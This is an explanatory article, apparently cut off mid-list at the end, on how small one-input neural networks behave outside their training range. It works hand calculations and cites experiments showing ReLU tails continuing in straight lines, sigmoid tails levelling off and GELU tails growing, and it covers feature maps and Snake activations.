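# What small neural networks do where they have no training data, and why this motivates interpretability

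## What a small network is and where its data stop

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers by comparing the function's outputs with labels, which are the desired outputs for a collection of example inputs. The trained function returns an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike any of the examples. Nothing in the output indicates that it is a guess in those cases.

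Nobody can test a system on every input it will meet, so its behaviour on unseen inputs matters in practice. This is one of the main motives for interpretability, the research that explains a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. Networks with one input and a handful of internal elements are a convenient place to begin, because a reader can compute their outputs by hand and draw the whole function on paper. Their training data are consistent with almost any behaviour outside the range the data cover, but training tends to produce particular behaviours there, often regular enough for researchers to describe and sometimes to predict.

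### The formula

The simplest network that can draw a bent curve has one input x, one output f(x) and a single middle layer:

f(x) = c + a₁·φ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·φ(w₂x + b₂) + … + a_H·φ(w_H·x + b_H)

Each term after c is the contribution of one hidden unit. Hidden unit i multiplies the input by a weight wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function φ. The network multiplies the result by an output weight aᵢ and adds up the contributions. The number of hidden units, H, is the width of the layer. Each unit has three parameters and c is one more, so the network has 3H + 1 parameters in total. A network with three hidden units has 10 parameters, and one with a hundred has 301.

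The most common activation function in small examples is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves that level off on both sides, and GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU.

A ReLU unit outputs zero wherever wᵢx + bᵢ is negative. This expression changes sign at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ, the unit's breakpoint. The unit is on to the right of its breakpoint if wᵢ is positive and to the left if wᵢ is negative. Where it is on, it contributes a straight line of slope aᵢwᵢ. A sum of straight lines is a straight line, so f is straight between neighbouring breakpoints. The slope changes by aᵢ|wᵢ| at each breakpoint, going from left to right. The function is therefore a continuous chain of at most H + 1 straight segments.

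The network has somewhat less freedom than its parameter count suggests. Doubling wᵢ and bᵢ while halving aᵢ leaves the function unchanged, and *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) notes that infinitely many parameter settings produce each function of this kind. The curve's shape depends on where the breakpoints lie and how much the slope changes at each. The same paper observes that in a good fit, the breakpoints cluster where the true function bends most.

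### Three units, worked by hand

Take c = 1 and three ReLU units:

- Unit 1 has w = 1, b = 1 and a = 2. Its breakpoint is −1, and it is on to the right.
- Unit 2 has w = 2, b = −2 and a = −1.5. Its breakpoint is 1, and it is on to the right.
- Unit 3 has w = −1, b = −2 and a = 1. Its breakpoint is −2, and it is on to the left.

| Input x | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | f(x) = 1 + 2·(unit 1) − 1.5·(unit 2) + (unit 3) |
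|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 18 | 0 | −4 |

From left to right, the function falls with slope −1 until x = −2, stays flat until x = −1, rises with slope 2 to a peak at x = 1, and then falls with slope −1. There are no breakpoints beyond x = 1, so the function there is 6 − x, and its output at x = 100 is −94. Any ReLU network of finite width also becomes a straight line past its last breakpoint on either side. A network of sigmoid or tanh units instead approaches a constant on each side, because every unit levels off.

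### Fitting it to examples

Suppose the network has to fit four examples, written as (input, label): (−1.5, 1.2), (0, 2.9), (2, 4.3) and (3, 2.8). Its outputs at those inputs are 1, 3, 4 and 3, so it misses by −0.2, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2. The usual training error is the average of the squared misses, here 0.045.

Gradient descent lowers the training error in small steps, starting from parameter values that are usually random. At each step it computes how fast the error changes with each parameter, then moves each parameter in proportion to that rate, in the direction that reduces the error. For the constant c, the rate of change is twice the average miss, or −0.1. With a step size of 0.1, c rises from 1 to 1.01, and that change alone lowers the training error from 0.045 to 0.0441. A real run takes thousands of such steps, which would change c and all six parameters of units 1 and 2.

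Unit 3, by contrast, outputs zero at all four examples, and a slight change to its weights leaves it at zero. The rate of change of the training error is therefore zero for each of the unit's three parameters, and gradient descent on that error never changes them. A penalty such as weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, would still act on the unit. Unit 3 alone produces the slope of f at every input below −2. Changing its output weight from 1 to −50 lowers f(−10) from 9 to −399 but leaves the training error at 0.045. This is one example of how many functions can fit the same data.

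The labels may be partly random. If the true curve passes through 4 at x = 2, the label of 4.3 contains 0.3 of noise, which a good fit should not reproduce. *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7* (Sarle, 2002), a long-running guide for a newsgroup on neural networks, defines noise as variation in the labels that the network's inputs cannot predict. It adds that the average squared error on new cases can never fall below the variance of this noise, however much data one collects. The training error, however, can reach zero, because three units are enough to pass through all four examples exactly. Setting c to the leftmost label fits the first example, and a breakpoint at each of the three leftmost examples supplies the slope needed to reach the next. This exact fit also reproduces the noise in the labels.

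Because a low training error can come from copying noise, practitioners also use a held-out test. They set aside part of the examples, often at random, train on the rest and measure the error on the part set aside. If that error is much higher than the training error, the network has fitted noise. But both parts come from the same collection, so a held-out test normally covers the same region as the training data. An extra example at x = 2.5 would test the network from the worked example between 2 and 3, but not at 10.

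*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds this difference into its definitions. Ordinary generalisation concerns training and test inputs from the same distribution, whereas extrapolation error is the average error over inputs outside the region the training distribution covers. Measuring extrapolation error requires choosing which outside inputs matter and knowing the right answers for them, and a held-out set doesn't provide either.

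### Gaps and the outside

The training region is the range that the inputs cover, which in the worked example runs from −1.5 to 3. The network's outputs outside this region are its extrapolation, and the part of the function beyond the last example on either side is a tail. The training region can also contain gaps, which are stretches between examples. The widest gap here lies between 0 and 2, where the network's output rises to 5, higher than any label.

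A gap has training examples on both sides. A network that fits them well must come close to the labels at both edges, so it needs breakpoints to move far from those labels in between and return. A tail has examples on only one side, so a single wrong slope can move the output arbitrarily far from the correct value. Sarle reserves the word "interpolation" for cases with training examples close by on most sides, and warns that inputs inside large "holes" in the data may in effect require extrapolation. He reasons that if small changes in the input make only small changes in the correct output, a nearby example is a good guide and a distant one is not. Predictions are therefore fairly reliable in a narrow gap, while a wide gap resembles the region outside the data. A random held-out test can't show how the network behaves in a real gap, because examples missing from the full dataset are missing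 from both the training and test sets.

"Outside" is harder to define when a network has many inputs. The usual counterpart of the interval is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every training example. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that a new sample almost never falls inside the hull when the data have more than about 100 dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that most test samples do fall inside the hull in the low-dimensional space that underlies the activity of a network's last hidden layer. Whether a sample counts as outside therefore depends on the space in which the hull is drawn.

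### What universal approximation covers

Discussions of what networks can do outside their data often turn to the universal approximation theorem. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, proved a particularly general version, for essentially the formula above with any number of inputs. For any continuous target function g, any closed and bounded region K, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is some width and some setting of the parameters for which f differs from g by less than ε everywhere in K. Under mild conditions on the activation function, this holds if and only if that function is not a polynomial. Polynomials are excluded because, if the activation function is a polynomial of degree k, every sum of units is also a polynomial of degree at most k, whatever the width. ReLU is not a polynomial,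 so the theorem applies to it.

For a ReLU network with one input, the idea behind the theorem is to approximate a curve by joining points on it with straight segments. A network with ten units can approximate x² between 0 and 1 this way, using ten segments of equal width. The largest error is 0.0025, and with a hundred segments it falls to 0.000025. At x = 10, where the true value is 100, the ten-segment network gives 18.1 and the hundred-segment network gives 18.91. With more segments, the output would approach 19, still far from 100. Other networks that match x² equally well between 0 and 1 would give other values at 10, and the theorem does not determine which value a network gives there.

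The theorem holds for every continuous target, including two targets that agree on K and differ outside it, so it cannot determine which continuation is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) therefore limits the guarantee to the region of the training data. Even within that region, the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it leaves open the network's size, the values of its parameters and how an algorithm might find them.

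Some newer theorems extend beyond bounded regions. In *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, Hong and Kratsios (2024) consider inputs between 0 and 1 and targets that change by at most L per unit of distance. They show that there is a ReLU network with a small error within that range and an error bound outside it that grows by L for each further unit of distance. The bound depends on L, and examples from inside the range cannot establish how fast the target changes elsewhere. *Weighted universal approximation of differentiable maps on infinite-dimensional manifolds* (2026) covers unbounded regions by weighting the error. It too shows that a good approximation exists for a target already defined everywhere, but finite data do not supply such a target.

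### The first studies

Researchers ran into the problem in practice around 1990, when Kramer and Leonard reported that multilayer perceptrons, as layered networks of this kind are called, behaved anomalously in a fault-diagnosis task. In *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, Barnard and Wessels (1992) attributed this to a mismatch between the application and the technique rather than to a flaw in the network. They argued that some applications require answers only among the training examples while others also require extrapolation, and their simulations showed satisfactory performance in suitable applications.

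Haley and Soloway also published on the question in 1992. Xu and colleagues cite both studies as early demonstrations that such networks extrapolate badly when they learn simple polynomials. This description does not fit well with Barnard and Wessels's abstract, in which they discuss diagnosis and classification and defend the network.

In a newsgroup exchange the following year, a reader asked how one could be sure that a network taught y = cos x between −π and π would also produce the cosine outside that range. Armstrong (1993) replied that one cannot, and expected the output to be nowhere near it. He thought the best hope was a constant −1, the value of the cosine at both ends of the interval. A ReLU network might come close to that because the cosine is flat at −π and π, so short final segments that follow it would be nearly flat as well. If the examples had stopped at π/2, where the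 cosine falls most steeply, the same kind of fit would continue as a line with a slope close to −1. Its output would drop below −1 about one unit past π/2 and keep falling.

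## Two curves that agree on the data and part beyond them

A network with a single ReLU unit, f(x) = ReLU(x), exactly fits the three noiseless examples (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The two-unit network g(x) = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2.5) also fits them exactly, because its second unit outputs zero for every input up to its breakpoint at 2.5. But at x = 10, f outputs 10 and g outputs 10 − 3 × 7.5 = −12.5.

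The factor −3 is arbitrary. If we replace it with k, the output at 10 is 10 + 7.5k, which can take any value with a suitable choice of k. For example, k = 132 gives 1,000. The data doesn't determine the function between the training examples either, although changing it there takes more units. The sum ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.75) is a triangular bump between 0.25 and 0.75 and is zero everywhere else. Adding any nonzero multiple of it to f changes the function between the first two examples and leaves the fit exact.

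Another example at 0.5 would reveal this bump, but no number of examples between 0 and 2 can distinguish f from g. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) call extrapolation an ill-posed problem because the true function could behave in infinitely many ways outside the region of the examples.

### What the examples fix in each unit

How much the training examples constrain a ReLU unit depends on where its breakpoint is. If the breakpoint is inside the training region, the unit is on for some examples and off for others. It bends the fitted function among the examples, so a badly placed bend usually raises the training error.

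A unit with its breakpoint outside the training region is either off at every training example or on at every training example. The unit at 2.5 is off at all of them. Like unit 3 in the earlier worked example, it has no gradient, so training without weight decay leaves it at its random starting values.

An always-on unit contributes a straight line across the whole training region. Several such lines add up to one line, and the examples fix only the sum. Take p·ReLU(x + 1) + q·ReLU(5 − x) + c, whose breakpoints are at −1 and 5. Both units are on at all three examples, and the fit is exact whenever p = 1 + q and c = −1 − 6q. Two of the many solutions are:

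| p, q, c | x = −10 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3, 2, −13 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Gradient descent does change always-on units, but different solutions can have the same training error, so the one it reaches depends on its starting point. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* describes this geometrically. When several units are on for the same examples, the training error is flat in some directions of parameter space.

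Such units are common at the start of training. The same paper shows that when the starting weights come from normal distributions, the breakpoints follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, centred on 0. If the constants b have the same spread as the input weights w, only 35% of breakpoints start between 0 and 2. About 32% of units are initially off on all three examples, and another 32% are initially on for all three. For a training region from −3 to 3, about 20% of breakpoints start outside the region.

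Breakpoints can move during training, but results differ on how far. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that they cannot move much under its assumptions, while experiments in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* found that they moved towards where the target bends most. In both cases, if a unit is off for every training input, its breakpoint does not move.

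Past the last training example on either side, the function continues along its last segment until it reaches another breakpoint. There, a unit that was off for every training example switches on, or one that was on for every example switches off, and the slope changes by an amount that was never tested against an example.

The size of the random part is easy to estimate for the three examples. The He scheme, a common way to set starting weights, gives the input weights a variance of 2 and the output weights a variance of 2/H, where H is the width. If the constants also have a variance of 2, the always-off units to the right of the examples add a random slope to the right tail, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 at any width. A slope of 0.2 is small compared with the slope of 1 in the examples, but it moves the output by nearly 20 at x = 100, and the error differs with each new random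 start.

### The sine and its polynomial double

The three examples leave room for a second function because they are so few and because g has a sharp bend just where the examples stop. Aguilar and colleagues removed both features in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, using a smooth pair of curves and many more examples. One is sin(x), and the other is its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a standard approximation that matches the sine closely near 0:

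x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π the two curves look identical on a plot. The sine is 0 at π, 2π and 3π, where the polynomial is 0.007, 11.9 and 796, respectively.

The training set had 128 noiseless examples between −π and π, and the test covered π to 3π. Two networks, each with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units, differed only in their input. One received x, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x), a feature map that turns each input into a point on a circle.

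Aguilar and colleagues measured error as the average miss divided by the average size of the correct value, so a model that outputs zero everywhere has an error of 100%. They measured each model's error beyond π against both the sine and the polynomial. The table also includes TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data that receives the examples as part of its input and predicts without changing its weights.

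| Labels from | Input | Model | Error inside | Error outside, against the sine | Error outside, against the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | x | Network | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Sine | (sin x, cos x) | Network | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Polynomial | x | Network | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| Sine | x | TabPFN | 0.2% | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| Sine | (sin x, cos x) | TabPFN | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

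The two versions of the network fit the sine equally well inside the training region. Outside it, their errors differ by a factor of about 520. The version that received x did worse than a constant answer of zero. It also produced much the same errors whether its labels came from the sine or from the polynomial, and its continuation was wrong for both. (Any output of moderate size scores close to 100% against the polynomial, which grows into the hundreds.)

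SINDy, a method that fits a sparse combination of terms from a fixed library, continued the sine in yet another way. Its library contained powers of x up to the ninth. The fitted model matched the sine to within 0.05% inside the training region but missed it by more than 9,999% outside. When trained on labels from the polynomial instead, SINDy recovered the polynomial and continued it correctly.

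Changing TabPFN's input reduced its error from 226.2% to 0.1% with identical weights, so the improvement cannot have come from learning a better function in training. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, did fairly well even without the feature map, with an error of 8.9% outside the range of its examples. But when its examples came from the polynomial, it still continued them roughly as a sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. Its pretraining appears to have favoured periodic continuations, which helps only when the true function is periodic.

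A general preference for smooth functions can't decide between the two curves, because both are smooth everywhere. Dakhmouche and Gorji propose a preference for functions that satisfy simpler differential equations. This would probably favour the sine, whose second derivative is its negative, over the polynomial, whose derivatives are zero everywhere only from the tenth onwards. It would then give the wrong continuation whenever the polynomial had generated the data.

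### How well any test can tell two candidates apart

With noisy labels, even a choice between two known candidates can be hard. Proposition 1 of *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* puts a number on this. Its ingredients are:

- P₁ and P₂, two candidate functions, one of which generated the labels.
- n, the number of examples, with inputs drawn at random from the training region.
- ε, an upper limit on the typical difference between P₁ and P₂ in that region (the square root of the average squared difference).
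- σ, the standard deviation of the noise, which is normally distributed and independent between examples.
- Φ, the standard normal distribution function, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Let t = √n·ε/σ. According to the proposition, no test that uses only these examples can have a probability greater than Φ(t/2) of being right both when P₁ is the source and when P₂ is.

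Using the smaller of the two success rates matters because a test that always answers "P₁" is right every time P₁ is the source but never when P₂ is. The argument also applies to training error, held-out error and cross-validation, since each is computed from the same examples.

Suppose the candidates differ by 0.01, there are 100 examples and the noise is 0.1. Then t = 10 × 0.01/0.1 = 1, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69. No test can be right more than about 69% of the time under both candidates, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Reaching 95% would require t = 3.29, or about 1,080 examples. The sine and its polynomial differ by only 0.0016 on average over the training region, so reaching 95% at the same noise level would require about 42,000 examples.

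The proof reduces the choice to comparing two normal distributions. For fixed inputs, each candidate predicts a list of n labels, and noise scatters the observed labels around one of the two lists. The best test picks the list nearer to the observed labels. If S is the distance between the lists, this test is right with probability Φ(S/2σ). The average of S² over random inputs is at most n·ε². Since the probability of success grows more slowly as S² increases, its average over random inputs cannot exceed Φ(√n·ε/2σ), which is Φ(t/2).

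For f and g from the three-point example, ε is zero everywhere from 0 to 2. So t is also zero, and no test can exceed 50%, however many examples it uses.

Without noise, the bound no longer applies, and a single input where two known candidates differ is enough to tell them apart. Anyone comparing the sine with the polynomial could therefore distinguish them using the 128 noiseless examples. Aguilar and colleagues accept that their proposition sets no limit in this experiment. The network fails there instead because ordinary training doesn't compare two named candidates, and many other functions fit the 128 examples exactly.

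### Examples just past the boundary

Two curves that nearly coincide inside the training region may separate quickly outside it, so a few examples from beyond the boundary can distinguish them as well as many from inside. Suppose the candidates differ by ru at distance u past the boundary. Over a strip of width δ, the average of u² is δ²/3, so the root-mean-square difference is rδ/√3. With r = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.058. If the 100 examples with noise of 0.1 came from this strip, t would be 5.8 and the best test would be right about 99.8% of the time, compared with at most 69% before.

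An experiment tested the idea by fitting four models to the sine function by least squares, using 200 training examples between −π and 0 with noise of 0.01. One model used sin x and cos x, two were polynomials of degree seven and nine, and the fourth was a straight line. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the examples and scores the remaining fifth, selected the periodic model in 244 of 300 trials and one of the two higher-degree polynomials in the other 56. When the models were scored on 100 examples between 0 and π instead, the periodic model was selected every time.

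That strip was as wide as the training region. When Aguilar and colleagues narrowed it to 0.16, about 5% of that width, the success rate was 90%. At 0.02 it was 66%, well below the rate for cross-validation. The method therefore requires a strip wide enough for the difference between the curves to be detectable despite the noise, and someone has to obtain labels there.

Adding examples also only moves the point beyond which curves that fit the data can differ. A fourth example at (3, 3) rules out g, which gives 1.5 there, but ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 3.5) fits all four.

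### Supplying the missing structure

The feature map (sin x, cos x) works because x and x + 2π give the same point on the circle, so the network's output has to repeat every 2π. Every test input between π and 3π lands where training inputs have already been, so the network is extrapolating in x but not in the features.

Very few examples are enough to determine a simpler model. If the function must have the form u·sin x + v·cos x, the examples (0, 0) and (π/2, 1) give v = 0 and u = 1, which determines its value at every x. Without that restriction, 128 examples weren't enough to do this. But the same two examples also lie on the straight line y = 2x/π, and if that is the true function, the restricted model is wrong at almost every other input.

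The price of the repair is that someone has to know the structure, including its details. Aguilar and colleagues measured what mistakes cost on a function of two inputs that repeats every 2π in each. They report root-mean-square errors, for which always predicting the function's mean would score 0.369:

| Feature map | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|
| Correct frequency | 0.008 | 0.008 |
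| Frequency 2% too low | 0.006 | 0.052 |
| Frequency 10% too low | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| Frequency 10% too high | 0.071 | 0.298 |
| None | 0.012 | 0.554 |

A frequency 10% too low slightly improved the fit inside the training region but made the error outside it about 30 times larger, so a test on held-out data from inside the region would not have revealed the mistake. A frequency 10% too high did make the fit inside worse, probably because the inputs then go more than once around the circle. Some inputs with different labels then have the same features, and no network can fit both.

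Applying only part of the correct map can be worse than applying none. In a version with four inputs whose effects multiply, applying the correct map to one, two or three of them gave errors between 0.50 and 0.60 outside the training range, compared with 0.35 for no map and 0.009 for the full map. With one input, a network that had to learn the frequencies from random starting values had an average error of 0.736, compared with 0.004 for the correct map, though results varied widely between random starts.

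Correct features also need a suitable model. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and stay close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. The logarithm of x² is linear in log x, while the logarithm of 4^(x−1) is linear in x. Linear regression of log y on log x, fitted to noisy examples of x² between 1 and 2, had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10. Regression of log y on x, which assumes an exponential, had an error of more than 9,999%. A network given the same logarithms as the first regression had an error of 83.3%, barely below the 85.1% for a network given x. Taking logarithms brings distant inputs closer but leaves them outside the training region, so the network still has to extrapolate.

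Under Kepler's third law, which is four centuries old, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its orbit's size and its star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets with orbits smaller than half the distance between the Earth and the Sun, then tested them on 481 planets with wider orbits. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, while a neural network trained on the untransformed values had an error of 79.0%. The regression also recovered exponents of 1.493 for orbit size and −0.493 for star mass, close to the law's 1.5 and −0.5.

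### Periodic activation functions

An earlier repair put the periodic structure into the activation function instead of the input. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that the straight tails of ReLU networks and the level tails of tanh networks persist at any depth, so neither kind can repeat a sine indefinitely. They proposed an activation function called Snake:

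φ(z) = z + sin²(sz)/s

The number s sets the frequency of the ripple. A plain sine is periodic but hard to train, because shifting a unit's input by 2π gives the same output, which creates endless local minima. Snake's slope is 1 + sin(2sz), which is never negative, so the function never decreases.

In their experiment, a Snake network with s = 10 learned the frequency of sin(x) and continued the wave beyond the training examples, though with a slightly wrong amplitude. They also proved that sufficiently wide Snake networks can approximate any well-behaved periodic function on the whole real line. Like the universal approximation theorem, this result does not show that training finds the right weights. One obstacle is that each unit's output is a straight line plus a ripple, so the network's output is periodic only if the lines cancel exactly. A small leftover slope is hard to detect inside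 the training region, but the error it causes grows without limit outside it.

The choice of s also matters. Ziyin and colleagues recommend values from 5 to 50 when they expect a periodic target and 0.5 for ordinary tasks such as image classification, so the user again has to know roughly what to expect. Alternatively, they suggest learning s during training. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports much weaker results after following their setup. Whether s was trainable or fixed, Snake networks often drove the frequency as high as possible and missed the correct one. With a trainable s, they failed to learn even the Snake function itself.

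Dakhmouche and Gorji tried a change that doesn't assume a period. They summed sigmoid networks of different depths, which reduced the average squared error on a sine outside the training region from 1.172 to 0.082. On a tanh target, which the standard network already extrapolated well, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. A sum of sigmoid networks still approaches a constant far from the training data, so it must eventually stop following the sine.

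## A parabola fitted between -3 and 3

The training data do not determine a network's output outside the training range, but the activation function limits it to a few shapes. A parabola shows this clearly because neither a sloped straight line nor a level one can follow it. In the preprint *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on x² between −3 and 3 and evaluated them between −6 and 6. Each network had one hidden layer of 64 units, and they differed only in their activation function, which was ReLU, sigmoid or GELU. Training used full-batch Adam, a form of gradient descent that uses every example at each step and adapts the step size for each parameter. All three fitted the parabola almost exactly inside the training range and departed from it just outside.

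### ReLU continues in a straight line

At x = 3 the parabola has height 9 and slope 6, and a good fit has to come close to both. Past its last breakpoint, a ReLU network keeps whatever slope it has. If that slope is 6, the right tail is the line

9 + 6(x − 3) = 6x − 9

At x = 6 this line gives 27, but the parabola is at 36. The gap is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², the square of the distance past x = 3. It grows from 1 at x = 4 to 49 at x = 10 and 38,809 at x = 200.

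Rocha and colleagues derive this line from the slope of the parabola. A real network will only approximate it, because the last segment of a ReLU fit cuts across the curve instead of touching it at one point. For example, a segment that joins the parabola at 2.5 and 3 has a slope of 5.5 and reaches 25.5 at x = 6. A breakpoint beyond 3 would also change the slope outside the training range.

### Sigmoid levels off, but not at 9

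The sigmoid function is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = wx + b is the weighted input of the unit. Far to the right, a unit with a positive input weight approaches 1 and a unit with a negative one approaches 0. Far to the left it is the other way round. A unit that has come close to either limit is saturated, and further changes in x barely affect it. Once every unit has saturated, the output is constant:

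- The right plateau is c plus the sum of the output weights aᵢ of all units with positive wᵢ.
- The left plateau is c plus the sum of the output weights aᵢ of all units with negative wᵢ.

Neither sum has to equal 9, the value of the parabola at the edges. The fitted curve is still climbing steeply at x = 3, so the units cannot all have saturated there, and those that haven't raise the output further as x increases. In the network that Rocha and colleagues trained, one tail levelled off near 20 and the other near 23.

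Two units are enough to reproduce this behaviour. The network

−3 + 24·σ(x − 3) + 24·σ(−x − 3)

stays within 0.75 of x² throughout the training region. At x = 3 its first unit is exactly halfway up, with a contribution of 12 and another 12 still to come. The right plateau is therefore −3 + 24 = 21, and by symmetry so is the left.

We can replace the second unit with 28·σ(−0.875x − 2.913), which has the same height and slope at x = −3 as the original. This changes the output by less than 0.4 anywhere in the training region, but moves the left plateau from 21 to 25. The training examples determine the curve's height and slope at the edge of the region, but they only weakly constrain how much further a half-saturated unit rises beyond it.

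Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that sigmoid and tanh networks of any depth converge to constants exponentially fast outside the training region. A single sigmoid unit differs from its limit by at most e^(−|z|), which is less than 0.001 when |z| = 7. The first unit in the two-unit example reaches z = 7 at x = 10. But the rate depends on the input weights. A unit with an input weight of 0.01 and no constant would not reach z = 7 until x = 700, so a network can keep changing far outside its data before it levels off.

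### GELU grows on both sides

A GELU unit outputs z·Φ(z), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. This is 2.996 at z = 3 and −0.004 at z = −3, so away from zero the unit behaves much like ReLU. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that GELU and the similar Swish function (also called SiLU) have the same linear growth as ReLU far from zero. GELU and Swish are standard in transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

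Since one GELU unit is straight on one side and flat on the other, one might expect a GELU network to grow on the right and flatten on the left. The trained network instead grew without limit in both directions. Which side of a unit is flat depends on the sign of its input weight, and the network contained units of both signs. The smallest case is a pair:

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x·Φ(x) − x·Φ(−x) = x·(2Φ(x) − 1)

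The last step uses Φ(−x) = 1 − Φ(x). When x is large and positive, 2Φ(x) − 1 approaches 1 and the sum approaches x. When x is large and negative, 2Φ(x) − 1 approaches −1 and the sum approaches −x. The pair therefore grows like |x|, although each unit grows on only one side.

With suitable weights, such a pair is already a fair copy of the parabola. The network 22·GELU(x/4) + 22·GELU(−x/4) stays within 0.25 of x² between −3 and 3. The table compares its right tail with the straight line and the first pair of sigmoid units:

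| x | x² | Line 6x − 9 | Two sigmoid units | Two GELU units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 19.9 | 28.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 | 21.0 | 54.3 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 1,191 | 21.0 | 1,100 |

At x = 4 the three continuations lie within half a unit of one another. By x = 10 the sigmoid pair has levelled off, and the other two are only about half as high as the parabola.

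The GELU pair does best at x = 6 because its slope keeps increasing past the edge of the data, from 5.5 there to 6.9 near x = 5.7, before falling back to 5.5. Among the trained networks, too, the GELU network stayed closest to the parabola between −6 and 6. Its error grows without limit further out, so someone who tested only within that range might wrongly conclude that GELU had solved the problem.

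### Reading the tails from the weights

For a ReLU or GELU network with one hidden layer, anyone who has the weights can work out the slopes of the tails without running the network. A ReLU unit contributes a line of slope aᵢwᵢ where it is on, and a GELU unit approaches the same line. Hence:

- The slope of the right tail is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all units with positive wᵢ.
- The slope of the left tail is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all units with negative wᵢ.

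In the three-unit ReLU network worked out by hand earlier, the right tail is the line 6 − x. Units 1 and 2 have positive input weights, so they determine its slope, 2 × 1 − 1.5 × 2 = −1. Its intercept is c plus aᵢbᵢ for the same two units, or 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

Rocha and colleagues did this calculation on their trained GELU network. Of its 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Summing over the positive group gave a right-tail slope of +5.50, and summing over the negative group gave a left-tail slope of −5.93. Both sums agreed with the slopes they measured directly at x = 200 and x = −200, where the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180 instead of 40,000.

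The outputs alone provide a rough check on the slopes calculated from the weights. The output rises from 9 at x = 3 to 1,100 at x = 200, an average slope of 5.54, and the corresponding figure on the left is 5.94. Both are close to the slopes from the weights. The two sides differ even though the parabola is symmetric, because training never compared the outputs in the tails with target values.

Networks usually have both positive and negative input weights, but not always. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks, with widths from 4 to 128 and three random starts at each width, and 14 of them had both signs and grew on both sides. The other network ended up with only positive input weights, so its left tail returned to the constant c. It also had the worst fit in its group. This is far more likely to happen by chance in a narrow network. If each initial sign is a coin toss, all four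 units of the narrowest network have the same sign one time in eight, while 64 units almost never do.

A ReLU network can still fit the parabola well when all its input weights have the same sign. If they are all positive, for example, its output can stay at 15 up to x = −4, then fall with slope −6 to meet the parabola at x = −3 and follow it closely from there. Training rarely finds such a solution.

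The slope of a tail is harder to calculate in a deep ReLU network because it depends on which units in every layer remain on. For networks with many inputs, the theorem of Ziyin and colleagues allows a different slope in each direction away from the training data. Their proof uses only the activation function's behaviour at infinity, so it also applies to smooth functions that approach ReLU or tanh. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of unbounded error to networks with an unbounded numerical output and no normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal activity.

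### The same tails in other experiments

Ziyin and colleagues ran a similar test using networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. They fitted x, tanh(x), sin(x) and x², with training examples from −5 to −1 and from 1 to 5. Across 21 runs for each case, ReLU networks diverged in the tails and tanh networks levelled off. These were the same shapes as in the earlier test, which used one-eighth as many units and a different training region.

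One might still suspect that the shapes come from the way gradient descent moves the hidden units. An experiment by Hsieh (2020), in *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data*, speaks against this, because it left the hidden units at their random starting weights and fitted only the output weights. The target was x + 0.2x², with 100 examples and noise twice as large as the signal. Hsieh compared three activation functions, averaging 100 networks for each:

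- Sigmoid networks had bounded tails.
- Networks of Gaussian bumps, exp(−z²), returned to zero.
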